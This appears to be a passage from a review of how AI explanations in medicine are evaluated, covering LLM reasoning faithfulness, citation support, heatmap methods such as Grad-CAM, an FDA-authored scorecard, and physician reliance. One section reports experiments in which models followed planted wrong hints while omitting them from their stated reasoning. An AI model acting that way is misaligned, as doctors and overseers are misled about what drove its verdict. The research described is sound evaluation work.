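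One researcher did much of the checking and knew which model had written each explanation. This mattered most for grounding, where the share of Qwen3-32B's subgraphs that passed rose from 49.6% to 81.1% after the same researcher re-examined the failures. The paper reports that the re-examination changed the results by 5 to 19 percentage points, but its table shows changes of 12 to 32.

GPT-5 was one of the two models tested, but it also built the graphs, wrote the grounding questions and served as one of the three judges. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released newer models, so the percentages are already out of date. The method will probably remain useful for longer because it can assess whether an argument is adequate separately from whether the verdict is correct.

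### Whether written reasoning reflects what drives the answer

An accepted subgraph is sound but not necessarily faithful. The best medical evidence on faithfulness comes from experiments with exam questions. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 100 of these questions, giving up to five reasoning steps and quoting the part of the question that each step relied on. The researchers then hid the quoted words, one step at a time. Only about 10% of these deletions changed the answer.

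The 10% figure is even lower than the 23.3% that Bolla and colleagues found with other models, but redundant clues in the questions make both figures hard to interpret. The paper that reports the 10% figure also says that deletions improved answers more often than they harmed them. This is misleading because the improvement rate covers only questions the model had first got wrong, which for ChatGPT-5 was 8 out of 100. Across all the questions, average accuracy fell slightly for every model.

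A second experiment in the same paper gives much stronger evidence. The researchers added a hint to each question, such as "Hint: The correct answer is option B." When the hint was wrong, the models chose the suggested answer in 74% to 85% of cases, and their accuracy fell by 65 to 74 percentage points. ChatGPT-5 and Gemini almost never mentioned the hint in their explanations. Claude mentioned it about half the time but followed wrong hints just as readily.

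A model may understandably follow a hint from the person asking a question, but its explanation is a problem when it presents medical reasons for an answer the model would not have given without the hint. Something similar could happen with a fact-checker if a parent types "My doctor says aspirin is fine for children with flu, is that right?" If the doctor's reported opinion sways the verdict, the explanation may discuss only fever and dosage and not mention that opinion.

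Researchers found this weakness before medical studies examined it. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues showed that irrelevant features of a prompt, such as the position of the correct answer in the examples, could sway language models without the models mentioning those features in their reasoning. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues reported that models trained to reason at length also do not always disclose what influenced them. MedOmni-45°, a medical benchmark from the same year, tested models with seven kinds of hint. No model was highly accurate while also being open about the hints and resisting misleading ones.

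*Faithful or Just Plausible?* repeated the test of answer positions and found almost no effect, perhaps because newer models are more robust or because the questions were fairly easy.

Bolla and colleagues' results also cast doubt on the common practice of choosing a model with medical training to gain confidence in its reasoning. MedGemma, which Google trained on medical text, gave the most accurate answers of the six models tested, but only about 23% of the concepts it cited changed its answer when removed. The figure for DeepSeek-R1, a general model trained to reason, was about 33%.

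The other approach is to ask two models and trust the answer if they agree. On average, pairs of models gave the same answer 81% of the time, but their lists of key concepts overlapped by only 9%. Differences in wording may explain part of this low overlap, because even a single model's lists overlapped by only 3% to 14% when it answered the same question repeatedly. Still, agreement between two models on an answer may not confirm the reasons either one gives.

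Herrewijnen and colleagues object that existing faithfulness tests do not suit a language model's explanations of itself. The model's output varies from run to run, and asking for an explanation can make its answers worse. These problems are a good reason to distrust small effects in a single run, but they are a less persuasive objection to the hint experiment, in which wrong hints changed 72% to 82% of the answers.

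Exam questions also differ from fact-checking because the model has no documents to consult and must answer from what it learned in training. A checker given a guideline may depend more on the text it cites. But until developers test this for their own checkers, a doctor should treat the written reasoning as an argument for the verdict, not as a record of how the checker reached it.

### Whether citations support the statements they are attached to

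A citation gives the doctor something to check outside the model's own account. *When fluency outpaces provenance* suggests asking whether the source exists, whether it supports the specific claim, and whether it is adequate for the user's intended use.

Models still cite sources that don't exist and give wrong titles for real ones. *Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5* compared the model's references on orthopaedic guidelines with PubMed's records and found that 49.34% were correct in every detail. A small typing error counted as much as a wrong title, so the rest were not necessarily invented. A single medical student graded each set of references. The study didn't test whether the papers supported the recommendations, so the share of useful citations could be even lower.

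SourceCheckup, a 2025 audit by Wu and colleagues, used a language model to judge whether the web pages that chatbots cited supported their medical answers. According to a summary in *Verifiable by Construction* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), at least half of the responses were not fully supported. Giving a model access to a search engine did not solve the problem.

In a newer and more demanding test, Zhang and colleagues asked 14 language models 222 questions about heart disease and diabetes, with four American clinical guidelines as the source. The models had to support every clinical statement with a word-for-word quotation, so that a reader could check it without opening another document. Software checked whether each quotation appeared in the guideline, and a language model judged whether the quotations fully supported the statement.

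| Model | Statements with a genuine quotation | Statements that the quotation fully supported | Fully supported after a search for better quotations |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 99.1% | 78.3% | 92.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.3% | 75.6% | 92.7% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 97.6% | 72.0% | 92.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0% | 37.1% | 85.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.5% | 24.9% | 38.6% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 36.3% | 13.2% | 29.3% |

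The larger and newer models almost always quoted the guidelines correctly, but often quoted too little. For example, a model might write that children with flu should avoid aspirin because of Reye's syndrome and can take paracetamol every six hours instead. If the quotation mentions only Reye's syndrome, it is genuine and relevant but does not support the advice on paracetamol. Nearly all of Claude Opus 5's failures were like this. Long statements are harder to support fully, but the researchers found that length did not fully explain the gap.

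The last column is more encouraging. The researchers searched the guideline sections that each model had read and found better quotations for many of the unsupported statements. Most of what Claude Opus 5 wrote was therefore correct according to the guidelines, even though the doctor could not have confirmed it from the screen. A developer could add a second search for missing support. *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking* argues for tracing and correcting each claim in a long answer separately, because one reference at the end of a paragraph does not show which statements it supports.

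These results are not directly comparable with SourceCheckup's, so they don't show how much citations have improved. Zhang and colleagues also made the task easier than a doctor's. They wrote the questions from the guidelines, so the guidelines normally contained an answer, and all the models received the same retrieved sections. None of the models had to choose between conflicting trials or decide whether a source was out of date. The test therefore provides little evidence about whether a source is adequate for the decision at hand.

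Poor citation support matters because, in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), physicians' belief that a citation supported an answer predicted whether they deferred to that answer.

### Judging the argument on its merits

Even if an argument doesn't reflect how the model reached its verdict, a doctor can check whether it represents its sources accurately and whether its conclusion follows. Fok and Weld argue for verification on this basis, and Ghafoor and colleagues' results support their view. Most of the model reasoning that differed from the experts' passed the tests Ghafoor and colleagues applied, and in the hydroxychloroquine example the model's reasoning included a fault that the expert's review had not mentioned.

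*Using Large Language Models to Address Contextual Questions in Systematic Reviews* reports that researchers spent 10 to 60 minutes per review evaluating and fact-checking language models' answers. Doctors have far less time than that between appointments.

One solution is to point the doctor to the weakest step. *EviGen* (2026) trains a second, smaller language model to check each step of a clinical explanation, using explanations into which GPT-4o mini had inserted five types of error. The second model estimates the probability that each step is correct and flags doubtful steps with the likely type of error. This could save a doctor time if real mistakes resemble the inserted ones. But the model scores only the steps it receives, so it gives no score for a missing step.

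### Evidence that the reader cannot see

As the aspirin example shows, an argument can quote every source accurately and still leave out Reye's syndrome. Doctors who already know about the syndrome will notice the omission, but they have little need for the checker.

A checker can miss or omit evidence at several points. The version of CER that performs best on HealthFC ranks text by the words it shares with the claim, giving rare words more weight. A search for "aspirin is safe for children with viral infections" could miss the sentence "Salicylates have been implicated in Reye's syndrome in the young", which shares none of the claim's important words. A search by meaning might find it, but could miss other sentences. Vladika and colleagues' system uses only the short extracts that a search engine displays, so it could miss a warning further down the page. Even when the retrieved text includes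 a finding that conflicts with the verdict, a language model may leave it out of its explanation.

Ghafoor and colleagues' three tests would not reliably catch this last kind of omission, so an explanation could pass them all while omitting the study's most important result. The grounding questions come from what the model wrote, so they do not cover findings it ignored. The judges of relevance and sufficiency receive the claim and the model's reasoning but not the study, and they are instructed to assume that the reasoning's components are valid.

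Omissions from the explanation may not matter much for the claims in that experiment, because one real flaw is enough to show that a claim misrepresents a study. Similarly, one well-established, serious harm is enough to refute the claim that a drug is safe. But to support that claim, a checker has to show that it looked for serious harms and found none, so omissions are most dangerous when the verdict reassures the doctor.

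Misleading health claims often rely on leaving out relevant evidence. This fault, the fallacy of exclusion, was among the three most common that the experts and models identified in the 84 false claims. A checker that quotes only favourable evidence has the same fault.

A second model could help if it searched for evidence against the verdict instead of just giving its own. None of these studies tested that arrangement. Vladika and colleagues' list of questions already offers a simpler safeguard, because a doctor who sees that none of the five questions covers harms can add one that does. But this only works if the system then searches for the answer. If it answers from memory, the doctor cannot tell whether the model ever learned about the harm that matters.

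## How heatmaps and other visual explanations have been judged in medical imaging

Software that reads medical scans usually returns a label, such as "pneumothorax" (a collapsed lung), without a written argument for it. It often adds a heatmap, a coloured overlay that marks the regions that supposedly influenced the label. Most heatmaps are post-hoc explanations. Researchers have tested heatmaps against clinical needs for longer than any other type of explanation in medical AI, and some of their findings also apply to highlighted text and graph paths.

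### How Grad-CAM makes a heatmap

Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, introduced one of the most widely used methods. It works on convolutional neural networks, which pass an image through many layers of small filters. The last of these layers produces a stack of feature maps. Each feature map is a coarse grid of numbers that record how strongly one learned pattern appears in each part of the image. Grad-CAM then takes four steps:

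1. The network gives the image a score, y, for a finding such as pneumothorax.
2. For each feature map A_k, Grad-CAM calculates how much y would change if the numbers in the grid rose slightly. The average of these changes over the grid is the map's weight, α_k.
3. It multiplies each feature map by its weight and adds the results together, cell by cell.
4. It sets negative totals to zero and stretches the grid to fit the image.

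As a formula:

α_k = (1/Z) × Σ_ij ∂y/∂A_k,ij

heatmap = ReLU(Σ_k α_k A_k)

Z is the number of cells in the grid, i and j are a cell's row and column, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Suppose two feature maps have weights of 0.5 and −0.2. A cell with values of 4 and 1 in those maps gets 2.0 − 0.2 = 1.8 and appears hot. A cell with values of 1 and 4 gets 0.5 − 0.8 = −0.3, which becomes zero, so the cell stays blank.

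The grid was 14 by 14 in the networks Selvaraju and colleagues used, so a small lesion may occupy a single cell. Step 4 also discards evidence against the finding, which physicians have said they want to see. Selvaraju and colleagues offered a variant that reverses the sign of the gradients to highlight the regions that count against the finding instead.

The Grad-CAM paper also tested whether the heatmaps were faithful to the network. It masked patches of 2,510 photographs, measured how much the network's score changed, and compared the changes with the heatmaps. The rank correlation was 0.254, where 1 would mean perfect agreement. This was higher than for the older methods tested, but still weak for a method that people use to show why a model made a decision.

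### How LIME and SHAP differ

LIME and SHAP can explain a model without using its feature maps. LIME divides an image into patches of similar colour, hides random combinations of them and records the model's score each time. It then fits a simple formula that adds up one weight for each visible patch. LIME highlights the patches with the largest weights.

SHAP uses Shapley values, a way of dividing credit among the players in a game. A region's value is the average amount it adds to the model's score over every order in which the regions could appear. Suppose a model gives a score of 0.1 with both regions of an image hidden, 0.5 with only region A visible, 0.3 with only region B and 0.9 with both. Region A adds 0.4 if it appears first and 0.6 if it appears second, so its value is 0.5. The same calculation gives region B a value of 0.3. A real image has too many combinations of regions to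 try them all, so SHAP estimates the values.

Hiding patches of an image can give the model unfamiliar input, as can deleting sentences from a fact-checker's evidence. This may be a particular problem with X-rays, because air looks black on them and a blacked-out patch could itself resemble a finding.

### Whether heatmaps depend on the model

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, proposed two tests that researchers still use. In the first, they replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer, and redrew the heatmaps. A network with random weights has learned nothing, so its heatmaps should look different from the trained network's. In the second, they trained a network on shuffled labels. They noted that if a heatmap stays the same when the diagnoses attached to CT scans are random, it cannot have explained how the scans relate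 to the diagnoses.

Grad-CAM passed both tests. Guided backpropagation, which produces crisp, attractive outlines, failed, and so did a combination of the two methods. The failed heatmaps looked very much like the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines in a picture without using any model. Grad-CAM's pass was not clear-cut, because on one measure of similarity its heatmaps stayed about as close to the originals as those of the methods that failed.

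Adebayo and colleagues used photographs, handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging* (Arun, Gaw and colleagues, 2020), which Adebayo co-authored, repeated the random-weights test on chest X-rays. Of eight methods, five failed on X-rays of collapsed lungs and two on X-rays of pneumonia. Guided backpropagation passed on both this time, but the threshold was different. A method passed if randomising the weights changed its heatmap as much as switching to another patient's X-ray would.

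*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) showed that the results also depend on the images and the task. Guided backpropagation passed too when the researchers designed tasks in which the right answer depended on one of several objects in the picture. A developer therefore has to run the test on the model and images in question. A pass shows only that the heatmap changes when the model loses everything it has learned.

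### Whether heatmaps find the disease

Arun and colleagues also measured how well the heatmaps located disease. They used a score from 0 to 1 that rises when a heatmap covers the diseased area and falls when it colours the rest of the image. For comparison, they averaged all the marked areas in the training and validation images into one overlay that was the same for every patient, and they trained networks specifically to locate the disease.

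| | Collapsed lung | Pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Worst heatmap method | 0.024 | 0.160 |
| Fixed overlay, the same for every patient | 0.142 | 0.465 |
| Best heatmap method (XRAI) | 0.224 | 0.519 |
| Network trained to locate the disease | 0.404 | 0.596 |

XRAI was the best method at finding disease and the only one that did significantly better than the fixed overlay, which contains no information about the patient. But it failed the random-weights test on both datasets, which put it among the worst methods at reflecting the model. A hospital that wants to locate lesions would do better to use a network trained for that purpose, as Arun and colleagues recommend, though its outline would not explain another model's output.

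The heatmaps also varied from one training run to the next. When the researchers trained the same type of network twice on the X-rays of collapsed lungs, only two of the eight methods produced maps with a similarity above 0.5, on a scale where 1 means identical. The best scored 0.643, compared with 0.976 for networks trained to locate the disease. The heatmaps could still be right, because two networks can reach the same diagnosis in different ways. But a doctor could see a different explanation after a routine retraining, even if neither the patient nor the diagnosis had changed.

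In 2022, Saporta and colleagues found that heatmaps performed worse than radiologists. Their test images, from Stanford Hospital, have become a standard benchmark. According to *SHAMSUL* (2023), two radiologists with 18 and 27 years of experience outlined ten types of finding. Three other radiologists then marked the same images to show how well a person could do. *Beyond Diagnosis* (2025) explains that a heatmap scores a hit if its hottest point falls inside the outline.

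In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) tested newly trained models on 520 findings from this benchmark. Radiologists scored a hit for 88.8% of the findings. Grad-CAM's hit rate was 57.5% with a convolutional network and 38.1% with a vision transformer, a newer design that divides an image into patches and relates them to one another.

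A heatmap that highlights the right place can still be weak evidence that the model found the abnormality. On X-rays from the training hospital, Grad-CAM's hottest point fell in the right place for 96.4% of enlarged hearts, but the heart is large and nearly always in the same position. *Rethinking weakly supervised localization on chest radiographs* (2026) proposes a control for this, which is to move a marked box to another position without changing its size and count only the improvement over the moved box as evidence of finding anything. The study applies the same rule to the radiologists' own boxes. At the Vietnamese hospitals in Chapagai and colleagues' study, Grad-CAM found only 5.3% of cases of pleural thickening, which can appear in many places along the lining of the lungs.

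### What neurosurgeons and dermatologists made of the heatmaps

Jin, Li and Hamarneh (2022), in *Evaluating Explainable AI on a Multi-Modal Medical Imaging Task*, tested 16 heatmap methods on a model that graded brain tumours from four types of MRI scan. Six neurosurgeons rated how closely the highlighted areas matched their own judgement. One said they spent 90% of their time on the contrast-enhanced scan. Comments like this led the researchers to develop a measure that accounts for which scan the heatmap highlights as well as where.

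For each scan, the measure takes the share of the heat that falls inside the tumour and weights it by how much the tumour on that scan matters to the model's accuracy, then adds the results. Suppose the contrast-enhanced scan has a weight of 0.8 and another scan has 0.2. A heatmap with 30% of its heat inside the tumour on the first scan and 90% on the second scores 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.42, even though it would look excellent to someone who saw only the second scan.

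The researchers had two clinical requirements, that an explanation reflect how the model reached its decision and that it help doctors judge whether the decision was right. None of the 16 methods met them. Jin and colleagues then published guidelines in 2023 for judging whether an explanation is understandable, clinically relevant, truthful, plausible and quick to compute.

Results were more favourable in a skin cancer study, *Explainability agreement between dermatologists and five visual explanations techniques* (Giavina-Bianchi, Vitor and colleagues, 2023). Two dermatologists graded 100 images of melanoma for asymmetry, irregular borders and uneven colour, then graded the heatmaps from five techniques on the same features. Grad-CAM did best, with total or partial agreement in 93.6% of the ratings.

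This figure is much less impressive than it sounds, because agreement was total in only 40% of ratings. For asymmetry and borders, the lesion and the heatmap were each graded 0, 1 or 2, and a difference of one counted as partial agreement. Two grades picked at random would agree at least partially 78% of the time.

Some of the agreement was also accidental, as the researchers acknowledge. LIME divides a lesion into irregular patches, so its maps nearly always look asymmetric, as most melanomas do. Eigen-CAM often highlighted a rectangle covering the whole lesion, which included the abnormal colours. The paper names Grad-CAM as the best technique for colour, but Eigen-CAM did slightly better in its results, with total or partial agreement in 98% of ratings against 96% for Grad-CAM.

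The model had classified all 100 melanomas correctly, so the experiment could not show whether the heatmaps look different when the model is wrong. The dermatologists' preferences didn't match the agreement scores. LIME had the second-highest agreement score, but one dermatologist ranked it fourth and the other ranked it last.

### Whether a sensible heatmap means a correct verdict

Chapagai and colleagues tested whether a heatmap looks odd when the diagnosis beside it is wrong, as a doctor might reasonably hope. They trained their two models on X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and applied them to X-rays from the same hospital, from Stanford and from two hospitals in Hanoi. Each model made 303,768 decisions about whether a particular finding was present. Between 47% and 66% of the findings each model reported were false alarms, so the test included many errors to detect.

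The researchers measured how far each heatmap concentrated on the chest:

enrichment = (share of the heat inside the chest) ÷ (share of the image that the chest occupies)

If the chest fills half the image and contains 80% of the heat, the enrichment is 1.6. For the convolutional network, median enrichment was between 1.55 and 1.67 at every hospital, for both correct findings and false alarms.

The table shows how well two signals separated correct findings from false alarms for this network. Each number is the probability that a correct finding scores higher than a false alarm, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

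| Hospital | Concentration of the Grad-CAM heatmap | Model's confidence |
|---|---|---|
| NIH, where the model was trained | 0.484 | 0.646 |
| Stanford | 0.487 | 0.607 |
| Hanoi | 0.618 | 0.685 |

Confidence helped modestly to screen out false alarms everywhere, but the heatmap helped only in Hanoi. There, keeping the half of findings with the highest confidence reduced the share of false alarms from 56.6% to 42.1%, while keeping the half with the most concentrated heatmaps reduced it to 50.3%. At the NIH, choosing by heatmap was slightly worse than keeping every finding.

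Combining confidence and enrichment did not help detect errors. The researchers fitted a formula using both signals at the NIH, then applied it elsewhere. For both models and all three sites, they could rule out an improvement of more than 0.011 on the scale in the table. In Hanoi, adding the heatmap signal made error detection worse for the convolutional network. At the NIH, predictions with concentrated heatmaps had been wrong slightly more often, and the formula was fitted to that pattern, but in Hanoi such predictions were more often right. The researchers call this a reversal, though the original effect was very small and a different mix of diseases probably explains much of the change.

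LIME and SHAP didn't rescue the idea. Nor did the random-weights test predict the failure, since the Grad-CAM maps from both models passed it.

The study's main weakness is that enrichment is a crude measure. A heatmap on the wrong lung can score as well as one on the lesion, though a radiologist would notice the difference. The researchers did not ask radiologists to use the heatmaps. Still, the results show that a heatmap in a sensible part of the body provides little reassurance that the accompanying verdict is right.

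### A framework from scientists at the FDA

Software that analyses medical images cannot use the US exemption for decision support that clinicians can check, so its makers may have to show the FDA that its explanations work. *Evaluating Explainability* (Lago, Zamzmi and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to do this. All four researchers work in the FDA's Center for Devices and Radiological Health, but the article gives their own views, not FDA policy.

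They suggest that every explanation method should come with a scorecard. One part describes the method, its intended users, its known failures and how its developers validated it. The other part reports results on four criteria:

| Criterion | What it asks | How a developer can measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Does the heatmap stay similar after a small change to the image? | Add noise, rotate the image or lower the radiation dose, then compare the heatmaps |
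| Plausibility | Does the heatmap match what experts consider relevant? | Compare it with an outline of the lesion or a record of where radiologists looked |
| Fidelity | Does the heatmap reflect how the model works? | Randomise the model's weights, delete highlighted regions, or try the method on a simple model whose rules are known |
| Usefulness | Does the heatmap help a clinician do the task? | Compare clinicians' accuracy and speed with and without it |

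Consistency and plausibility can both be measured by overlap, which is the area two regions share divided by the total area they cover together. If a heatmap highlights 100 pixels, a lesion covers 60 and they share 40, the overlap is 40 ÷ 120, or 0.33.

Lago and colleagues want developers to apply the criteria in the order shown. Only methods that pass the first three would go on to a study with clinicians, the most expensive test. They took inspiration from Jin and colleagues' guidelines, but thought too many of the measurements in those guidelines involved people to be practical for manufacturers and regulators.

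The case study used 150 synthetic mammograms, half of which contained a lesion. Because the images were synthetic, the researchers knew exactly where each lesion was and could vary the radiation dose, which would be unethical with patients. They trained a model to detect lesions with a radius of 7 mm, then tested it on lesions of 5 mm so that it would make some mistakes. They compared Eigen-CAM, which draws the dominant pattern in the feature maps, with Ablation-CAM, which switches off parts of the model in turn and measures the effect on the prediction.

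The heatmaps changed noticeably with radiation dose and image angle, even though the model's accuracy stayed about the same. Ablation-CAM matched the lesions better than Eigen-CAM and had higher fidelity, which is unsurprising because Eigen-CAM's formula does not depend on which finding the model is predicting. The study did not test whether the heatmaps were useful.

The framework clearly improves on publishing a few attractive heatmaps, but the order of its tests is questionable. Lago and colleagues describe a flawed model that separates sick patients from healthy ones by reading patient information in the background of the image. A heatmap that highlighted this text would have high fidelity and low plausibility. Under their order, it would fail the plausibility test before anyone had measured its fidelity, even though a hospital would need to see it. It would be safer to test fidelity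 first and treat an implausible but faithful heatmap as a warning about the model.

One of their examples of fidelity is also doubtful. When they deleted the hottest region of an image and ran the model again, the prediction stayed the same but the heatmap changed a lot, which they interpret as a sign of higher fidelity. But the model may not have needed that region, since it reached the same prediction without it.

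The framework sets no pass marks. Lago and colleagues say that developers should define and justify their own for each task, so two manufacturers could report the same scores and reach opposite conclusions.

Few researchers have done even this much testing. Of the 102 papers Jin and colleagues looked at that used explanations for medical images, only 5% had evaluated the explanations with both calculations and physicians. *Responsible artificial intelligence in medical imaging* (Fahad, Sadib and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 24 studies from 2020 to 2025 and found that radiologists or other experts had not evaluated most of the heatmaps.

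### The claim that explanations are only 30–40% faithful

*Beyond Post hoc Explanations* (Singh, Hathaway and colleagues, 2025) states that LIME and SHAP achieve "only 30–40% fidelity" to what medical imaging models do. But the review's own pooled fidelity scores are 0.38 for SHAP, 0.54 for Grad-CAM and 0.81 for LIME, so the claim is right for SHAP but not for LIME.

The scores are also correlations between the importance a method assigns to regions and the effect of hiding them, so a correlation of 0.38 does not mean that 38% of explanations are faithful. The review's conclusion that explanations misrepresent the model's reasoning "in 55–68% of cases" does not follow from these scores. The review also describes the 2021 article by Ghassemi and colleagues as an experiment on physicians, when it is an argument. Other evidence gives good reason to doubt heatmaps, but the 55–68% figure adds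 little to it.

### Why showing where a model looked is not enough

A radiologist who diagnoses an enlarged heart might report that the heart is wider than half the chest. This statement gives a location, an observation and a rule that connects the observation with the diagnosis. A heatmap gives only the location. A hot patch over the heart could mean that the model relied on the heart's size or on the presence of a pacemaker, which people with heart disease are more likely to have.

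Arun and colleagues give a similar example. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a tube into the chest, so a model can learn to recognise the tube instead of the disease. A heatmap might reveal this if the tube lies well away from the collapsed area, but if the two overlap, the heatmap looks the same as one from a model that had learned the disease.

For some networks, mathematics shows how little a heatmap can add. The convolutional network in Chapagai and colleagues' study averages its final feature maps and combines the averages into a score. Before Grad-CAM removes the negative values, the heatmap for such a network obeys this equation:

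sum of the heatmap's cells = number of cells × (score − constant)

This network's map has 10 by 10 cells, so if the score exceeds the constant by 3, the cells add up to 300 whether the finding is real or a false alarm. The heatmap adds only information about how that score is distributed over the image. In a confident false alarm, the misleading evidence usually lies in the chest, as it does for a real finding.

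### The case for heatmaps

Heatmaps have helped developers find shortcuts, which are accidental patterns that let a model give the right answer for the wrong reason. Selvaraju and colleagues trained a model to tell doctors from nurses in photographs, and Grad-CAM heatmaps showed that it relied on faces and hairstyles. The researchers then found that 78% of the doctors in the training images were men and 93% of the nurses were women. After they added images of female doctors and male nurses, accuracy on a more balanced set of images rose from 82% to 90%.

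This is the best argument for heatmaps, and the results from Hanoi do not undermine it. A developer can look at hundreds of heatmaps, form a suspicion and test it by changing the data, so it doesn't matter much if some of the heatmaps are misleading. A doctor with one patient and one heatmap can't run that test. Even for developers, the method works best when the shortcut is in a specific part of the image. A model that relies on the overall look of images from portable X-ray machines, which hospitals often use for sicker patients, may not produce a distinct hot patch.

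Defenders of heatmaps can also cite evidence that they contain real information about disease. In *Comparing radiologists' gaze and saliency maps generated by interpretability methods*, Bigolin Lanfredi, Arora and colleagues (2021) tracked the eyes of five radiologists as they read chest X-rays. On one measure, Grad-CAM heatmaps matched the radiologists' gaze about as closely as the radiologists matched one another. But a model can use the same areas of an image as a radiologist and still interpret them incorrectly.

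*CheXseg* (2021) combined Grad-CAM heatmaps with experts' outlines to train a network that marks disease on chest X-rays. This closed 57.2% of the gap between radiologists and the best method that used no expert outlines. The network's markings overlapped with the reference outlines better than radiologists' did for three findings and worse for the rest. Heatmaps can be useful for training, although here the experts' outlines were available to correct them.

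Giavina-Bianchi and colleagues suggest using heatmaps more cautiously at the bedside. In their view, a heatmap on the lesion does not justify trusting a prediction, but one on a clearly irrelevant area could be a reason to ignore the prediction. The rule is sensible, but it would seldom have applied to the convolutional network in Chapagai and colleagues' study, because fewer than 3% of its heatmaps put a smaller share of their heat on the chest than an even spread would.

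### Methods that might be better

Several alternatives to heatmaps are meant to show what a model detected as well as where. Concept-based models first estimate features that a doctor would recognise, then use them to make a diagnosis. A skin cancer model might score a mole's asymmetry, border and colour, and a dermatologist who disagreed with the border score could correct it. Arun and colleagues recommend considering this approach but warn that it depends on the features being useful and reliable. The basic design also doesn't prevent a "border" score from reflecting something else in the image that helps to predict cancer, much as a text checker's choice of sentences can encode its verdict.

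Interpretable models may also be less accurate. Singh and colleagues estimate that they score about 0.06 to 0.07 lower than opaque ones on a scale where 1 is perfect, but errors elsewhere in their review make the estimate hard to rely on. Arun and colleagues cite the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin's argument that accuracy and interpretability need not conflict, especially when the data consist of meaningful features. Blood test results fit that description better than the pixels of a scan do.

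Prototype methods show similar images from the training data. A radiologist can compare the two scans directly, but the model may have matched them for a reason the radiologist cannot see. The hospital clinicians whom Tonekaboni and colleagues interviewed also found such examples of little use.

Counterfactual images show how a scan would have to change for the model to give a different answer. If the model stops predicting an enlarged heart when software shrinks the heart, but not when software removes a pacemaker, the doctor learns that the prediction depends on heart size and not on the pacemaker, which a heatmap cannot show. It is hard to change only one thing and still produce an image that could belong to a real patient. Synthetic data make this easier. Lago and colleagues' dataset can provide the same breast with and without a lesion, which is not possible for a patient in the clinic.

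Another approach is to build the map into the model. *MedicalPatchNet* classifies a chest X-ray patch by patch and displays each patch's contribution, so it needs no separate method to explain its output. The paper compares it with Grad-CAM and two related techniques on the Stanford benchmark. Even a perfectly faithful map of this kind would show only where the evidence was.

There is much less evidence for all these alternatives than there is against heatmaps. The explanations in the studies that Fahad and colleagues reviewed mostly came from Grad-CAM (or a related method), LIME or SHAP. Chapagai and colleagues suggest testing written explanations the way they tested heatmaps, by checking whether the explanations detect errors at a new hospital better than the model's own confidence does. This would also be a good test for AI fact-checkers.

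### What carries over to text and graphs

Adebayo and colleagues designed their tests to work with any explanation method, and *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) applied them to text as well as images. A fact-checker's highlights could easily be as independent of the model as an edge detector's output. For example, software that highlights every sentence sharing words with the claim would pick out the sentence about aspirin and children whatever the model had learned. If the highlights stay the same after someone randomises the model that gives the verdict, they do not explain the verdict.

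Fact-checking has equivalents of the fixed overlay. Abstracts usually end with their conclusions, so a program that always highlights the last sentence may agree well with experts without analyzing the text. For a graph, the equivalent is the shortest path between a drug and a disease, which anyone can find without using the neural network. Developers should report how much better their explanations are than these baselines.

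Arun and colleagues' retraining test would also suit GNNExplainer and similar tools for graphs. If two networks trained on the same graph give the same verdict but different paths, a doctor should not treat either path as the established mechanism.

Highlighting shows location but not meaning, which is a less serious problem for text than for images. A doctor has to interpret a highlighted patch of an X-ray, but can directly assess the statement in a highlighted sentence about Reye's syndrome. It may still be unclear whether the model treated that sentence as evidence for or against the claim being checked. Edges in a graph fall between the two, since an edge labelled "treats" has a clear meaning but one labelled "is associated with" could indicate benefit or harm.

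A doctor can also check a quotation against its source, while a radiologist checking a heatmap can only look again at the scan whose meaning is in doubt. The poor hit rates of heatmaps are therefore not a reason to expect quotations to be equally poor evidence.

A radiologist can see the whole X-ray, so they can notice a lesion that the heatmap missed. A doctor using an AI fact-checker sees highlights only from the documents it retrieved. Even if the highlighted quotation is good, those documents may not mention a relevant risk, such as Reye's syndrome. Tests of heatmaps don't address this problem, because the evidence that matters is always in the image.

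## Whether explanations help clinicians catch wrong answers

Tests of heatmaps, graph paths and citations measure the quality of an explanation, but a patient benefits only if the explanation improves a clinician's decision. The usual argument for explanations is that people who see one will accept right outputs and reject wrong ones more often than they would with the output alone.

Testing whether explanations help clinicians catch wrong answers requires showing them some wrong answers, and several medical experiments did not. In *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, physicians saw only advice that experts had verified, with or without explanatory marks on the X-ray. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* also covers only correct advice, a limitation noted in the paper. These experiments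 can show that explanations make people more willing to take good advice, but a well-written explanation might make them just as willing to take bad advice.

### Appropriate reliance

People rely on an AI system appropriately if they follow it when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong. To measure this, researchers ask people to answer a question alone, show them the system's answer and let them change their own. They then calculate two rates:

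- Relative AI reliance: of the cases where the person was wrong and the system was right, the share in which the person switched to the system's answer.
- Relative self-reliance: of the cases where the person was right and the system was wrong, the share in which the person kept their own answer.

Ideally, both would be 100%. Someone who always defers to the system scores 100% on the first and zero on the second.

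*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* reports both rates for 46 dermatology physicians from 21 countries. Each physician answered 16 multiple-choice questions, then saw the answer from CORA, a language-model system that searches guidelines and a textbook. They rated whether each passage CORA cited supported CORA's answer, then kept or changed their own answer. The table, calculated from the published counts, shows how many decisions were correct.

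| | CORA right (644 decisions) | CORA wrong (92 decisions) | All 736 decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physician alone | 473 (73%) | 48 (52%) | 521 (71%) |
| Physician after seeing CORA's answer and citations | 577 (90%) | 31 (34%) | 608 (83%) |

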